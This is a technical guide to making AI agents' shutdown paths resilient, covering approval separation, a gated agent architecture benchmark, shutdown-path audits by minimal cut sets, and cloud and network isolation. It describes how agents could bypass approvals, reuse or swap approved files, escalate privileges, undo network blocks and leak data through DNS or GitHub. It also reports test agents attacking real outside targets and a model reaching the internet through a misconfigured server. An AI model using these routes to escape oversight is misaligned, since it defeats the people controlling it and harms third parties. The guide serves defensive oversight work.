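A company of three people can't fill five roles, but it can avoid giving one person the most dangerous combinations of powers. All three can have the power to stop the system. Each restart can require approval from two of them, including one who isn't responsible for the current deadline. The company can send its logs to an outside provider, under an account that requires two people to delete anything. If only two people work there, an outside director or a contracted security firm could act as the second approver. When that person can't be reached, the company can send them an automatic message and wait a fixed period before restarting,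 so they have a chance to object. The delay doesn't replace a second approval, but it makes a secret restart harder. Emergency credentials let one person bypass all of these controls, so access to them needs to be divided in the same way.

### When agents approve other agents

An agent may not be an independent second approver, though using one is tempting because it's available at any hour. Jing quotes an August 2026 analysis by Kovrr, which argues that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, by routing them through one another. This slightly overstates the difference, since colleagues also collude or approve each other's requests unread. But two agents may run the same model, read the same planted instruction and use accounts that the same program created, and an agent that can create a second agent can also create its own approver.

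An agent may trigger a stop, because a mistaken stop usually causes only an interruption. Restarting the system or changing the stop mechanism should require approval from at least one human whose account no agent can use.

Jing tested whether a prompt could make models respect an approval rule. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 proposed actions five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden action. These figures count a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request, so they fairly measure what happens when no human answers. An attentive human would improve the results, since GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its calls.

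Jing's alternative places four roles between the agent and the operating system. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor runs what the gate approves, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log. Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases and added the protections in stages. The table covers 117 disguised attacks and 54 legitimate tasks.

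| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Dividing the roles helped, but almost a third of the attacks still got through. The last large improvement came from the sandbox, which restricts what a program can do regardless of who approved it. The deployed version also had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, or 17 of the benchmark's 74 openly dangerous operations. As in the prompt test, a request for approval counts as permission in these results.

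Two faults that Jing found also apply to restart approvals. In an early version, approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and then swap it. Two of seven such attacks deleted a test file. The gate now records a digest, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, and the executor checks it before running anything. The other fault let an agent reuse an old approval. Limiting each approval to one use raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%. A restart approval should likewise name the exact version and settings of the agent and expire after one use. Otherwise, the pipeline could start the faulty agent after two people had approved the repaired one.

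The 7.7% figure comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks for real, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five the model had predicted. One deleted a file outside the permitted area because the sandbox didn't restrict deletions on another drive. Jing worked alone on a single Windows machine and didn't test agents that collude, which is the problem Kovrr raises. The experiment also didn't measure how easily an agent could persuade a human approver.

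*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with groups of agents. L3M is a system from Amazon for running agents that create other agents and write their own tools. An agent can give permissions to the agents it creates, but not to itself. A new agent starts with no more authority than its parent, apart from access to the parent's own records. Only a human can approve a build file, and any edit cancels the approval. L3M also supports dividing work so that one agent can build a program but not run it, while another can run it but not alter it.

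Some of these rules have machine-checked proofs, but the proofs cover individual checks, not the safety of a whole session. They also depend on what the human grants at the start. An agent with the broadest permission, called "wild", can reach its own permission file through an unrestricted command line, and only a review could stop it.

For risky actions, a second model without tools reviews the request and can exchange arguments with the agent. If they still disagree, a human decides. If nobody is present, a preset rule either rejects or approves the action. Eisenach and colleagues tested this review on 37 programming tasks. It added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds to each reviewed command, with no significant effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands would have gone to a human.

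The reviewer initially judged about two thirds of the commands safe. When it did not, about nine in ten second rounds ended with it judging the command safe. The tasks were ordinary work, so the reviewer may have been right to change its verdict. But a reviewer that changes its verdict this often after hearing from the requester would be a poor second approver for a restart.

L3M also combines the powers to stop and restart, since a parent agent with permission to create others can stop one and start another without review. If a human stops only the child, the parent may be able to create a replacement and continue the work. To prevent this, the human would have to withdraw the parent's permission to create agents or stop the parent too, which in L3M also stops every agent below it.

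## How to audit shutdown paths for shared access

A parent agent's power to replace a stopped child would not appear on most diagrams of shutdown paths, because stopping the child doesn't use it. An audit looks for such powers systematically. It determines how many elements an outage or an intruder would have to disable to defeat every path, and which combinations would do so.

The method is a small version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a 1981 NRC handbook as the leading technical source on the technique. For shutdown paths, the procedure has seven steps:

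1. Fix the scope and the threats.
2. List every shutdown path.
3. Record what each path needs and who or what can defeat it.
4. Expand these lists from assigned permissions to effective ones.
5. Calculate the minimal cut sets.
6. Rank the cut sets and repair the worst.
7. Repeat after every relevant change.

### Scope and threats

The scope lists the agents under audit, the threats and the time allowed for a halt. The calculation in step 5 assumes that any path still working can stop the agent in time. A token revocation that takes eight hours to take full effect is too slow if the agent can empty a bank account in ten minutes, so the auditor should not count it as a path.

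The audit needs separate lists for outages and attacks. Elements like the retailer's pipeline belong only on the attack list, because a halt doesn't depend on them but they can be used to reverse it. Anything the agent's own credentials already control counts as captured from the start.

The auditor also has to decide how far back to trace each chain. An account depends on an identity provider, which may run on a cloud company's machines, which contain another company's chips. A first audit can sensibly stop at the last element the organisation can configure itself, and record the names of the suppliers beyond it. The finished record lists what an attacker would need to capture, so the organisation should keep it where neither the agents nor the accounts under audit can read it.

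### The inventory record

One way to find every path is to ask the administrators of each layer how they would halt the agent if they couldn't reach anyone else. This may turn up unofficial methods, such as cancelling the card that pays for the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are running. An agent missing from the registry may have no shutdown path.

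The auditor then fills in one record for each path.

| Field | What to record | Sharing it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The person, monitor or timer that starts the halt | Two paths that wait for the same alert |
| Operator account | The account that carries out the halt | One service account behind two consoles |
| Issuer of its credential | The service that issues or checks the login | A common identity provider |
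| Second factor | The device, and who can replace it | One phone that confirms every login |
| Recovery route | How a locked-out holder regains access, and who approves it | A help desk that can take over both accounts |
| Network route | Every connection between the operator and the component that acts | A single remote-access service |
| Software | Each program between trigger and effect | The same scheduler, or the same flaw in two copies |
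| Deployment pipeline | Whatever can install or change that software and its settings | One stored file that overwrites both halts |
| Cloud organisation | The top-level account that owns the component | An administrator above both paths |
| Supplier | Outside companies that run or maintain any part | A support team with access to both |
| People | Everyone whose absence would prevent the halt or whose orders could reverse it | One engineer or manager behind two roles |

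The entries should identify particular things. "Hardware key" on two records could mean one key or two, and only the serial number settles it.

Each record becomes a list of elements, and the calculation treats the loss or capture of any one as enough to defeat the path. This isn't true of an element with a backup. For example, if either of two engineers can trigger a halt, losing one doesn't prevent it. The auditor can enter such a path twice, once with each engineer, so that a cut set has to include both. The same method works when a restart needs two approvers. An intruder must capture both to reverse the halt, so each copy of the path lists one approver.

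### Password resets, role editing and secret storage

Shared access is often easy to miss in password resets, role editing and secret storage. Anyone who controls one of these functions can control the accounts that carry out a halt. An auditor who traces a halt from trigger to effect may miss them, because a normal halt involves no password reset or role change.

Anyone who can reset an account's password can sign in as its owner, unless a second factor prevents it. Microsoft lists six roles that can reset passwords in Entra ID, its identity provider. One of the weaker ones, Password Administrator, can reset passwords only for users with no administrator role and for holders of a few minor roles. But an engineer who halts agents through a separate operations console may have no administrator role in Entra ID, so a Password Administrator can reset her password.

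Resetting a password also locks out the account's rightful owner. According to *Reset Password*, by the security company Tenable, the owner often notices because attackers usually don't know the old password and can't restore it. That helps little with a shutdown path, because the engineer may notice only when she tries to stop the agent. Tenable advises that a help desk for ordinary users should not be able to reset the passwords of higher-level accounts. An account that can halt or restart an agent should count as higher-level, whatever its owner's job title.

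A broader permission can also include the power to reset passwords. In Okta, another identity provider, an organisation can create a custom role that lets its holder manage users. SpecterOps, which makes software for mapping access, counts that as the power to reset those users' passwords. Searching role names for "password" would not find such a role.

Anyone who can edit a role can change what all its holders may do, and anyone who manages a group can add members to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can gain excessive access when it inherits a role unintentionally. An auditor should therefore record who currently holds each role on a path and who can change each role and group.

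Storing credentials together can undo the separation between accounts. Many organisations keep passwords, keys and recovery codes in a program called a vault, and anyone who can read the whole vault or its backups can use every account in it. Deployment pipelines also hold keys to the systems they configure. If engineers need a password from the vault to halt the AI system, they can't halt it while the vault is down.

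### Assigned and effective permissions

An auditor who relies on a list of assigned permissions can overlook the most powerful accounts. Microsoft's Entra ID and its cloud service, Azure, have separate roles, and neither set gives access to the other. A list of Azure permissions might therefore show nothing for a Global Administrator, the highest role in Entra ID. But according to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, a Global Administrator can switch on a setting that lets them assign roles throughout the organisation's Azure resources. They can then give themselves control of its machines and firewalls.

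The chain can also start with a less conspicuous account. SpecterOps' *AZPrivilegedAuthAdmin* describes the Privileged Authentication Administrator role, whose holder can reset any login method for any user, including a Global Administrator. An intruder with that role could sign in as a Global Administrator, switch on the setting and take control of the machines, using only actions the system permits. This role therefore belongs on the audit's list for every path that uses Azure, even though its name doesn't mention Azure.

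Access gained in this way can outlast the role behind it. Organisations can make Global Administrator a temporary role that people activate when they need it, but Microsoft warns that deactivating the role doesn't switch off the setting that grants this access. The record of the change appears in a separate directory log, so an auditor who reads only the standard activity log won't find it.

Cloud companies provide tools that compute who can do what. Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer, for example, can list the virtual machines a given employee can delete. It covers only policies that allow access, so it overstates a person's access where another policy denies it. That error only wastes the auditor's time, but omissions are more dangerous. Policy Analyzer doesn't cover the separate roles in Google's Kubernetes service, which runs programs across groups of machines, so it could omit someone whose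 power to restart an agent comes from one of those roles.

Policy Analyzer's results also depend on the auditor's settings. It examines only the part of the organisation that the auditor selects and everything below it, so a query limited to one project leaves out roles granted at the organisation level. The holders of those roles are the most likely to have power over several paths. Policy Analyzer checks who can impersonate a service account only if the auditor requests this through the API or command line, and it expands a group to at most 1,000 members.

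Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a tool, IAM Access Analyzer, that combines several kinds of policy to find each account's total effective permissions. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the customer must first select the resources to monitor, and this analysis is unavailable to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS lists only storage buckets, database snapshots and certain database tables and streams as supported resources, which leaves out virtual machines, firewalls and the AWS vault for secrets. The tool can therefore show who can edit a pipeline's stored file or delete logs in a bucket, but not who could terminate the agent's machines. An empty result may mean that the analysis failed. The tool reports such failures separately, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*.

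Attack-path graphs can reveal chains of access that lead to a shutdown component. Each account, group or machine is a point, and a link from one point to another means that the first can take control of the second, for example by resetting its password. Software then searches the graph for chains from any starting account to the shutdown component. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that SpecterOps' BloodHound Enterprise now maps AWS and Microsoft's identities for AI agents alongside Okta, Entra ID, the code-hosting service GitHub and other systems. This breadth matters because a chain often crosses between two companies' products, and neither company's own analyser would follow it across.

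| Tool | What it computes | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer | Access under policies that allow it | Kubernetes roles, storage access lists, denials, large groups |
| AWS's IAM Access Analyzer | Effective permissions on selected storage and databases | Machines, firewalls, secrets, failed analyses |
| SpecterOps' BloodHound | Chains of control across several products | Systems it has no data from, suppliers, people, outages |

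An access graph covers only systems that supply it with data, so it may omit a firewall with its own local accounts or a supplier's support staff. It shows who could take control of part of a shutdown path, but not which parts must be available for a shutdown to work. BloodHound customers can now connect their own AI agents to its findings. An organisation should never connect an agent under audit, because the findings would show it how to reach the accounts that can stop it.

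### Calculating the minimal cut sets

After the expansion, each path has a list of elements, and losing or capturing any one of them defeats the path. All the paths fail together when the lost or captured elements include at least one from every list. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a hitting set (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016, *The minimal hitting set generation problem*). The minimal cut sets of a group of shutdown paths are therefore the minimal hitting sets of their lists.

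In symbols, let L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ be the lists for n paths. A set T of captured elements defeats every path exactly when

T ∩ Lᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n.

Suppose a stop command depends on a login service and a scheduler, and a network block depends on the same login service and a firewall. Then

(login or scheduler) and (login or firewall) = login or (scheduler and firewall).

The right-hand side gives the two minimal cut sets, {login} and {scheduler, firewall}. The set {login, scheduler} also defeats both paths, but it isn't minimal because the login service alone is enough. The smallest cut set is {login}, and its size, one, is the main result of the audit.

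An auditor can do the calculation by hand, one path at a time. Each element of the stop command's list is a cut set for that path alone, which gives {login} and {scheduler}. The auditor then checks these sets against the network block. {login} also defeats the network block, so it stays. {scheduler} doesn't, so the auditor adds each element of the network block's list to it in turn, which gives {scheduler, login} and {scheduler, firewall}. The auditor deletes {scheduler, login} because it contains {login}. With more paths, the auditor repeats these steps for each additional list.

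The number of minimal cut sets can grow quickly. Five paths with ten elements each and nothing in common have 100,000. But an auditor who only wants to know whether capturing three elements could defeat every path can ignore cut sets with more than three. If there are 40 elements in all, a short program can test each element, all 780 pairs and all 9,880 triples in a moment.

The general problem is NP-hard for the large dependency diagrams that cloud companies use. Zhai, Chen and colleagues report in *Check before You Change* that an earlier system needed about 35 hours to analyse a service with 30,528 components. Their system, CloudCanary, analysed one with 1,183,360 components within eight minutes. An audit of five shutdown paths involves far fewer components than either service.

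Using existing software is still safer than writing a new algorithm, because even published algorithms can contain errors. Reiter published one in 1987 for diagnosing faulty machines by finding hitting sets, and *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (2025) cites a 1989 correction to it. Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona surveyed twenty algorithms and released ready-to-run implementations.

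An auditor can check the arithmetic by calculating the minimal hitting sets of the cut sets. This should give back the original lists, except any list that wholly contains another. In the example, the minimal hitting sets of {login} and {scheduler, firewall} are {login, scheduler} and {login, firewall}, which match the original lists.

That check can't detect an element missing from the lists. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from an electricity research institute, recommends reading each cut set to confirm that it would cause the failure, then looking for missing single points of failure and for symmetry where the design suggests it. If two firewall administrators hold the same role but only one appears in the cut sets, a record is probably incomplete.

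### A worked example with five paths

An invented insurer runs an agent that settles small claims, and it has a shutdown path at each of the five layers. Staff can stop the orchestrator, the software that starts and schedules the agent. They can also revoke its tokens, terminate its machines, block its outgoing traffic (an egress block) or tell the tool gateway to refuse its calls. The lists below leave out laptops, phones and individual staff to keep the example short. They use these letters:

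- I is the identity provider.
- O, R, M, F and G are the orchestrator, the revocation script, the machine console, the firewall console and the gateway console.
- Lm and Lf are separate logins for the machines and the firewall.
- C is the cloud organisation, the top-level account that owns the insurer's resources at its cloud provider.
- P is the deployment pipeline.

| Path | One identity provider | Separate logins | Shared cloud organisation found | Pipeline found |
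|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator stop | I, O | I, O | I, O | I, O, P |
| Token revocation | I, R | I, R | I, R | I, R, P |
| Machine termination | I, M | Lm, M | Lm, M, C | Lm, M, C, P |
| Egress block | I, F | Lf, F | Lf, F, C | Lf, F, C, P |
| Tool-gateway stop | I, G | I, G | I, G | I, G, P |
| Smallest cut set | {I} | {I, M, F} and three others | {I, C} | {P} |
| Size | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At first, everyone signs in through the same identity provider, so its loss or capture defeats all five paths. The insurer then gives the machine and firewall administrators their own logins. To defeat all five paths, an intruder now needs the identity provider, which defeats three of them, plus one element from the machine list and one from the firewall list, so the smallest cut set appears to have three elements.

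The auditor next fills in the cloud organisation field. The firewall is virtual and belongs to the same cloud organisation as the machines. An administrator of that organisation can withdraw both teams' rights, whichever login the teams use. The auditor therefore adds C to both lists, and capturing the identity provider and the cloud organisation is enough.

The last problem is in the pipeline field. The insurer uses one pipeline to install settings for both the identity provider and the cloud organisation, so anyone who controls the pipeline can add an administrator to each. SecurityBrief UK warns of this pattern of access spreading from code-hosting platforms and identity providers into production and cloud systems. P now appears on all five lists, so the shutdown paths still share access.

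Like the retailer's pipeline, this one is dangerous only if captured, so against outages the smallest cut set is still {I, C}.

### Repairing the example

The insurer can restore a size of 3 by removing the pipeline's control over the cloud organisation and moving the firewall to a second cloud organisation, D, with different administrators. It can then also remove the pipeline's control over the identity provider.

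| Path | Pipeline can't change cloud settings | Firewall also in organisation D | Pipeline also can't change the identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator stop | I, O, P | I, O, P | I, O |
| Token revocation | I, R, P | I, R, P | I, R |
| Machine termination | Lm, M, C | Lm, M, C | Lm, M, C |
| Egress block | Lf, F, C | Lf, F, D | Lf, F, D |
| Tool-gateway stop | I, G, P | I, G, P | I, G |
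| Size of smallest cut set | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of cut sets of that size | 2 | 18 | 9 |

Neither of the two main repairs is enough alone. If the insurer moved the firewall but left the pipeline in control of the identity provider and the original cloud organisation, an intruder could disable every shutdown path by capturing the pipeline and any one element on the firewall's list. Removing the pipeline's control of the identity provider doesn't raise the minimum number of elements an intruder must capture above three, but it halves the number of three-element combinations that would disable every path. The pipeline can keep installing new versions of the orchestrator, because that gives it power over only one path.

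The insurer still has to decide how to change the cloud settings. If it builds a second pipeline but both pipelines take their files from the same code-hosting account, that account replaces P on the lists. The insurer needs to either give each pipeline its own account and approvers or have two people make these rare changes by hand.

The separate logins also need separate recovery routes. If the machine administrators recover a forgotten password through their work email, and they open that email through the identity provider, an intruder who controls the provider can take over the machine login. The identity provider (I) then goes back on the machine-termination list, and the smallest cut set falls to 2, because compromising the identity provider and the firewall console would be enough to disable every shutdown path.

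Even after these repairs, the size is only 3, because three of the five paths still depend on the identity provider. Giving the gateway its own login would raise the size to 4. Adding a sixth path that signs in through the identity provider would leave it at 3, just as extra paths left the shared-cause term unchanged in the beta-factor model.

### Ranking what remains

A smaller cut set usually deserves attention first, but a larger one can be more likely to fail. *An Auditing Language for Preventing Correlated Failures in the Cloud* (Zhai, Piskac and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of data copied to two servers. Each server can reach the internet through either of two switches, but both routes pass through the same core router. The minimal cut sets are the router alone and the two switches together. If each device has a 0.2 chance of failing, the arrangement fails with probability 0.2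 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232, and the router accounts for most of that. If the router failed only once in 1,000 demands, the pair of switches would be the greater risk.

An organisation with good failure records can rank cut sets by how likely each is to fail by accident. When considering attacks, the auditor can rank them by size and then by how hard each would be to capture, because two accounts that share a weak recovery process may be easier to capture than one well-guarded machine.

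EPRI also lists importance measures, which rank single elements. One of them, risk achievement worth, compares the total risk if an element has definitely failed with the risk under normal conditions. In a simpler version for shutdown paths, the auditor assumes that an intruder has captured one element, removes every path that element defeats and calculates the smallest cut set for the rest. After the insurer's first repair, an intruder who has captured the cloud organisation needs one more element, while one who has captured the firewall console needs two more. The cloud organisation should therefore have priority for repair and closer monitoring.

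Software can also propose repairs. CloudCanary takes a reliability goal, such as having more than a chosen number of elements in the smallest cut set, and searches for changes that would meet it. It was designed for cloud services, and an engineer would still have to judge whether a proposed change makes a shutdown path slower or harder to use.

### Setting a target and accepting some sharing

For the shutdown paths to survive any k simultaneous losses or captures, the smallest cut set needs at least k + 1 elements. For an agent that drafts internal reports, 2 elements may be enough, so that no single stolen account or outage disables every path.

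For an agent that can move money or change production systems, 3 is a better minimum, because taking one path out of service for maintenance can reduce the number of captures needed by one. For example, with the insurer's firewall out of service, an agent could defeat the remaining four paths by capturing the identity provider and the machine console. A system that normally requires 3 captures would still require 2 during maintenance, so it could survive one. The count should exclude any element that the agent's own credentials already control.

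Reaching the target against every threat may be impossible or too expensive. For instance, the insurer's two cloud organisations belong to the same cloud provider. The smallest cut set has three elements when the threat is stolen customer accounts, but only two, the cloud provider and the identity provider, when the threat is a failure or compromise of the cloud provider. The insurer could buy a firewall from another company or accept the shared cloud provider for that threat.

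Accepting a shared element is easiest to justify when losing it also halts the agent. A power supply can meet that condition, but a cloud provider may not, because its management service could fail while the machines kept running, leaving the insurer unable to terminate them. Acceptance is also reasonable when the element would be much harder to capture than anything else on the lists and the organisation would quickly learn of its capture. A high replacement cost isn't enough, because an expensive element can still be easy to capture.

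The written acceptance should name the element, the paths it affects, the threats it covers and the smallest cut set that results. It should also give the reason, any extra monitoring and an expiry date. Someone other than the element's owner should sign it, since the owner has an interest in avoiding the work of separation.

### Suppliers and people

An audit that relies on software tends to leave out suppliers. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A record of only the organisation's own administrators would have omitted the compromised component.

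Using two suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either, because both may rely on a third. Zhai (2015) observes that customers who rent from several cloud companies can't identify what those companies share, because the companies won't disclose it. Zhai, Chen and Wolinsky proposed a partial solution called INDaaS, an auditing system that uses cryptography to count the components two companies share without either revealing its full list. Both companies have to take part, and the count doesn't identify which component needs replacing. Most customers will have to ask narrower questions, such as whether a supplier's emergency login uses the same identity provider as their own. Auditors should record an unanswered question as possible sharing.

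Access tools list accounts, so people are easy to overlook. If one engineer administers both the machine login and the firewall login, she belongs on both lists. The insurer's smallest cut set then falls from 3 to 2, because an intruder who deceives or coerces her only has to compromise one other thing, the identity provider. For outages, the auditor checks whether anyone else could do her job. If she is the only person who knows how to use either console, both paths are unavailable while she is on holiday.

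The auditor should therefore list names as well as roles, and include managers who can give orders to the people in those roles. This often reveals the dangerous combinations of powers described earlier, when one person holds two roles that looked separate on the organisation chart.

### Repeating the audit

A single audit goes out of date quickly. Zhai, Chen and colleagues describe a Gmail upgrade that configured several copies of a service to use the same vulnerable component, which later left users without access to their data for many hours. They also cite a rate of 58 network updates a week at Google. At that rate, a network would change about 3,000 times between annual audits.

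CloudCanary stores its earlier results and analyses only the parts that an update affects. An organisation can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping its path lists in a file and recalculating the cut sets whenever someone changes a role, a recovery route, a supplier or a pipeline. It can then reject any change that would shrink the smallest cut set below the target size. This check should run outside the pipelines it examines, because otherwise anyone who took control of a pipeline could switch it off.

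Automatic checks will miss a new recovery route that nobody has recorded in the inventory file, so someone needs to rebuild the inventory from the live systems at regular intervals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular reviews of privileged systems by third parties, who are less likely to assume that last year's records were complete. Live drills can then reveal elements that even a careful inventory omits.

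## Separating compute and network access

In the insurer's repaired design, machine termination and the egress block count as separate paths because different people hold the logins and different cloud organisations own the equipment. That is justified only if an administrator of one organisation can't take over the other and the machines stay off after termination, and default settings don't guarantee either condition.

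### Six ways to stop the computing

Suppose the insurer runs its agent in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Kubernetes spreads the containers across a cluster of virtual machines rented from a cloud company. The physical or virtual machine that a container runs on is its host. The table lists the stops from narrowest to widest.

| Stop | Credential used | Who can reverse it | What may restart the work |
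|---|---|---|---|
| End a process | Login to the host | Anyone with a similar login | The host's service manager |
| Delete a container | Cluster account that can delete containers | Anyone who can create containers | The cluster's controller; scheduled jobs |
| Drain the cluster | Cluster account that can close hosts to new work and evict containers | Anyone who can reopen the hosts | An autoscaler that adds hosts |
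| Terminate virtual machines | Cloud role that can terminate them | Anyone who can create machines from the same image | An autoscaling group; a standby region |
| Suspend the cloud account | Login of an organisation administrator | The same administrators; the provider's support staff | Copies in other accounts |
| Cut the power | Physical access, or a login to a remote power controller | Anyone with either | Servers set to start when power returns; a standby site |

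A wider stop catches more copies of the agent but also interrupts more unrelated work, so an engineer may hesitate to use it. Suspending an account can lock responders out of the logs they need. A cloud customer can't cut the power. A company with its own data centre can, but it also has to switch off the backup batteries and generators.

### What starts the work again

Most of the restart mechanisms in the table exist to keep a service running after a crash, but they also restart it after a deliberate halt. A Kubernetes controller, for example, keeps a target number of copies running. If the target is three and an engineer deletes one container, the controller creates another, usually within seconds. To stop the agent, she has to set the target to zero. Even then, some autoscalers will start the agent again when new claims arrive, and a deployment pipeline may restore the old target from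 its stored file.

Draining is a maintenance procedure, so evicted containers normally restart on another host. If the engineer drains every host, the containers wait for space, and an autoscaler may rent new machines for them. Kubernetes also lets an application's owner set a disruption budget, which is the minimum number of copies that must stay available. An ordinary drain stalls if evicting another container would leave fewer copies than that, so anyone who can edit the agent's disruption budget can delay the shutdown.

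An autoscaling group replaces terminated virtual machines until someone sets its size to zero. Software that manages a standby region may treat the shutdown as an outage and start copies there. The stop procedure should therefore list every restart mechanism and disable them all before terminating anything. Since that may take several minutes, the engineer should cut the agent's network access first. This order also gives her time to copy the disks before termination destroys the evidence on them.

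### How one administrator can become another

Separate logins for the cluster, the hosts and the cloud account provide little protection if each leads to the next.

| Starting access | What it can reach | How |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | The hosts | Start a container with full access to its host's disk |
| Host administrator | The cluster | Use the credentials of the containers running on that host |
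| Host administrator | The cloud account | Request a token for the role attached to the virtual machine |
| Cloud-account administrator | The hosts and the cluster | Run commands through the provider's management software, or take a cluster role |
| Cloud-organisation administrator | Every account in the organisation | Use an administrator role that those accounts trust |

An agent with permission to create containers could follow the same steps. It would start a container that can read and write the host's disk, which would give the agent control of the host. Each virtual machine can reach a metadata service, an internal address that supplies temporary tokens for whatever role the owner has attached to the machine. If that role can create machines or edit firewall rules, the agent can too.

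If the role attached to the insurer's machines could withdraw the machine administrators' rights, the agent would control part of the machine-termination path from the start, and the auditor would have to exclude that path. The smallest cut set for the other four paths would have two elements, the identity provider and any one element on the firewall's list, down from three in the repaired design.

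The insurer can break the upward links by configuring the cluster to refuse containers with access to the host, blocking containers from the metadata service, and giving the machines only narrow roles. The downward links are harder to remove because cloud administrators need some power over what they administer.

### Separate accounts and deny policies

An administrator of one AWS account has no permissions in another unless someone grants them. The insurer can therefore put the agent's machines, the stop controls and the logs in three separate accounts. The role that terminates machines must be in the agent's account, but the insurer can restrict its use to people signed in to the control account.

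An administrator of the agent's account could still delete the stop role unless an organisation-level deny policy prevents it. In AWS, this is a service control policy, which limits what anyone in a member account can do, including the account's root user. The insurer can write one that forbids everyone in the agent's account from changing or deleting the stop role. Google Cloud's deny policies work similarly and override any role that would otherwise allow the action.

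These policies have gaps that matter during a halt. AWS's policies don't apply to the management account, which runs the organisation, so no agent or pipeline should have access to it. They block requests but don't stop machines already running. They also don't restrict the special roles that AWS's own services, including autoscaling, use to act. A policy that forbids creating machines would therefore stop an engineer from starting one, but the autoscaler could still replace a machine she had terminated. A policy that is too broad can also disable the stop role.

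The insurer also needs a separate management network that the agent's machines can't reach. The cluster's control interface, the hosts' remote logins and the firewall's management page should accept connections only from that network. Many physical servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer that can switch the server on or off even after its operating system has crashed. On many models, an administrator of the operating system can add a user to this controller from inside the server, without knowing the controller's password. Unless the owner disables that local access, an agent that takes over a host can also gain the ability to switch it on or off remotely.

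### Where to put a network block

An engineer can block an agent's traffic at any of five places.

| Location | Who can remove the block | What may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Anyone with administrator rights inside it, possibly including the agent | Programs that ignore the sandbox's proxy settings |
| Host | Host administrators; an agent that escapes its container | Copies on other hosts |
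| Cluster | Anyone who can edit network policies or container labels | Containers that use the host's own connection |
| Cloud firewall | Administrators of the account or organisation | Open connections; the provider's own services |
| External device | Administrators of the device | Traffic that a changed route sends around it |

An agent that can change the network rules that confine it, even indirectly, can remove them. For example, Kubernetes applies network policies to containers by label, so permission to relabel a container can be enough to exempt it from a block. Its standard policies are also cumulative. If one policy permits no outgoing traffic and another permits a connection to some server, the connection goes through, so anyone who can create a policy can allow traffic that was meant to be blocked. Kubernetes also accepts these policies on clusters whose network software doesn't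 enforce them, so an auditor should attempt a forbidden connection as well as read the rules.

A cloud firewall may leave existing connections open after an engineer removes the rule that allowed them, so an agent may be able to keep using them. On AWS, this can happen with a security group, the firewall around each machine, because it keeps track of connections it has already allowed. Blocking the traffic with a network access control list, which checks each packet entering or leaving a whole section of the network, cuts these connections off immediately. Neither filters requests to AWS's own name-resolution service, which needs a separate rule.

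A block on an external device gives the best separation, because administrators of the host, cluster and cloud account need no login to the device. It works only if all the agent's traffic passes through the device, which the insurer's repair doesn't guarantee. The firewall belongs to cloud organisation D, but the machines belong to organisation C, whose administrators can route traffic to the internet around the firewall. C therefore belongs on the egress block's list, and the smallest cut set falls from 3 to 2, because capturing C and the identity provider defeats all five paths. A deny policy in C doesn't help, since C's administrators can delete it. The insurer could instead ask its payment provider to accept requests only from the firewall's address. A machine that bypassed the firewall could then reach the internet but not the payment system, so the smallest cut set would return to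 3, but only for payments.

### When an allowed service becomes a way out

Isolating an agent's machines does little to protect people outside if the agent can still reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cyber evaluation 122 times on seven models in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents had live internet access. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. AISI had switched off safeguards against misuse, so the rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most evaluations.

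A common remedy is to limit the agent to a list of approved destinations. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that even an agent with read-only access can leak private data by including it in a web address it requests, and argues that an approved list closes this route. The list works only if the approved sites can't pass data on. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site many programming agents need. It also left account credentials, which agents in later runs found and used. Terminating the first agent's machine would not have removed them.

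Name resolution can carry data in the same way. Suppose an agent has no internet access but can ask an internal server to look up names. It asks for a name that begins with stolen data and ends with an attacker's domain. The internal server forwards the request to the attacker's server, which reads the data and can put instructions in its answer. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training by exploiting a misconfigured name-resolution server.

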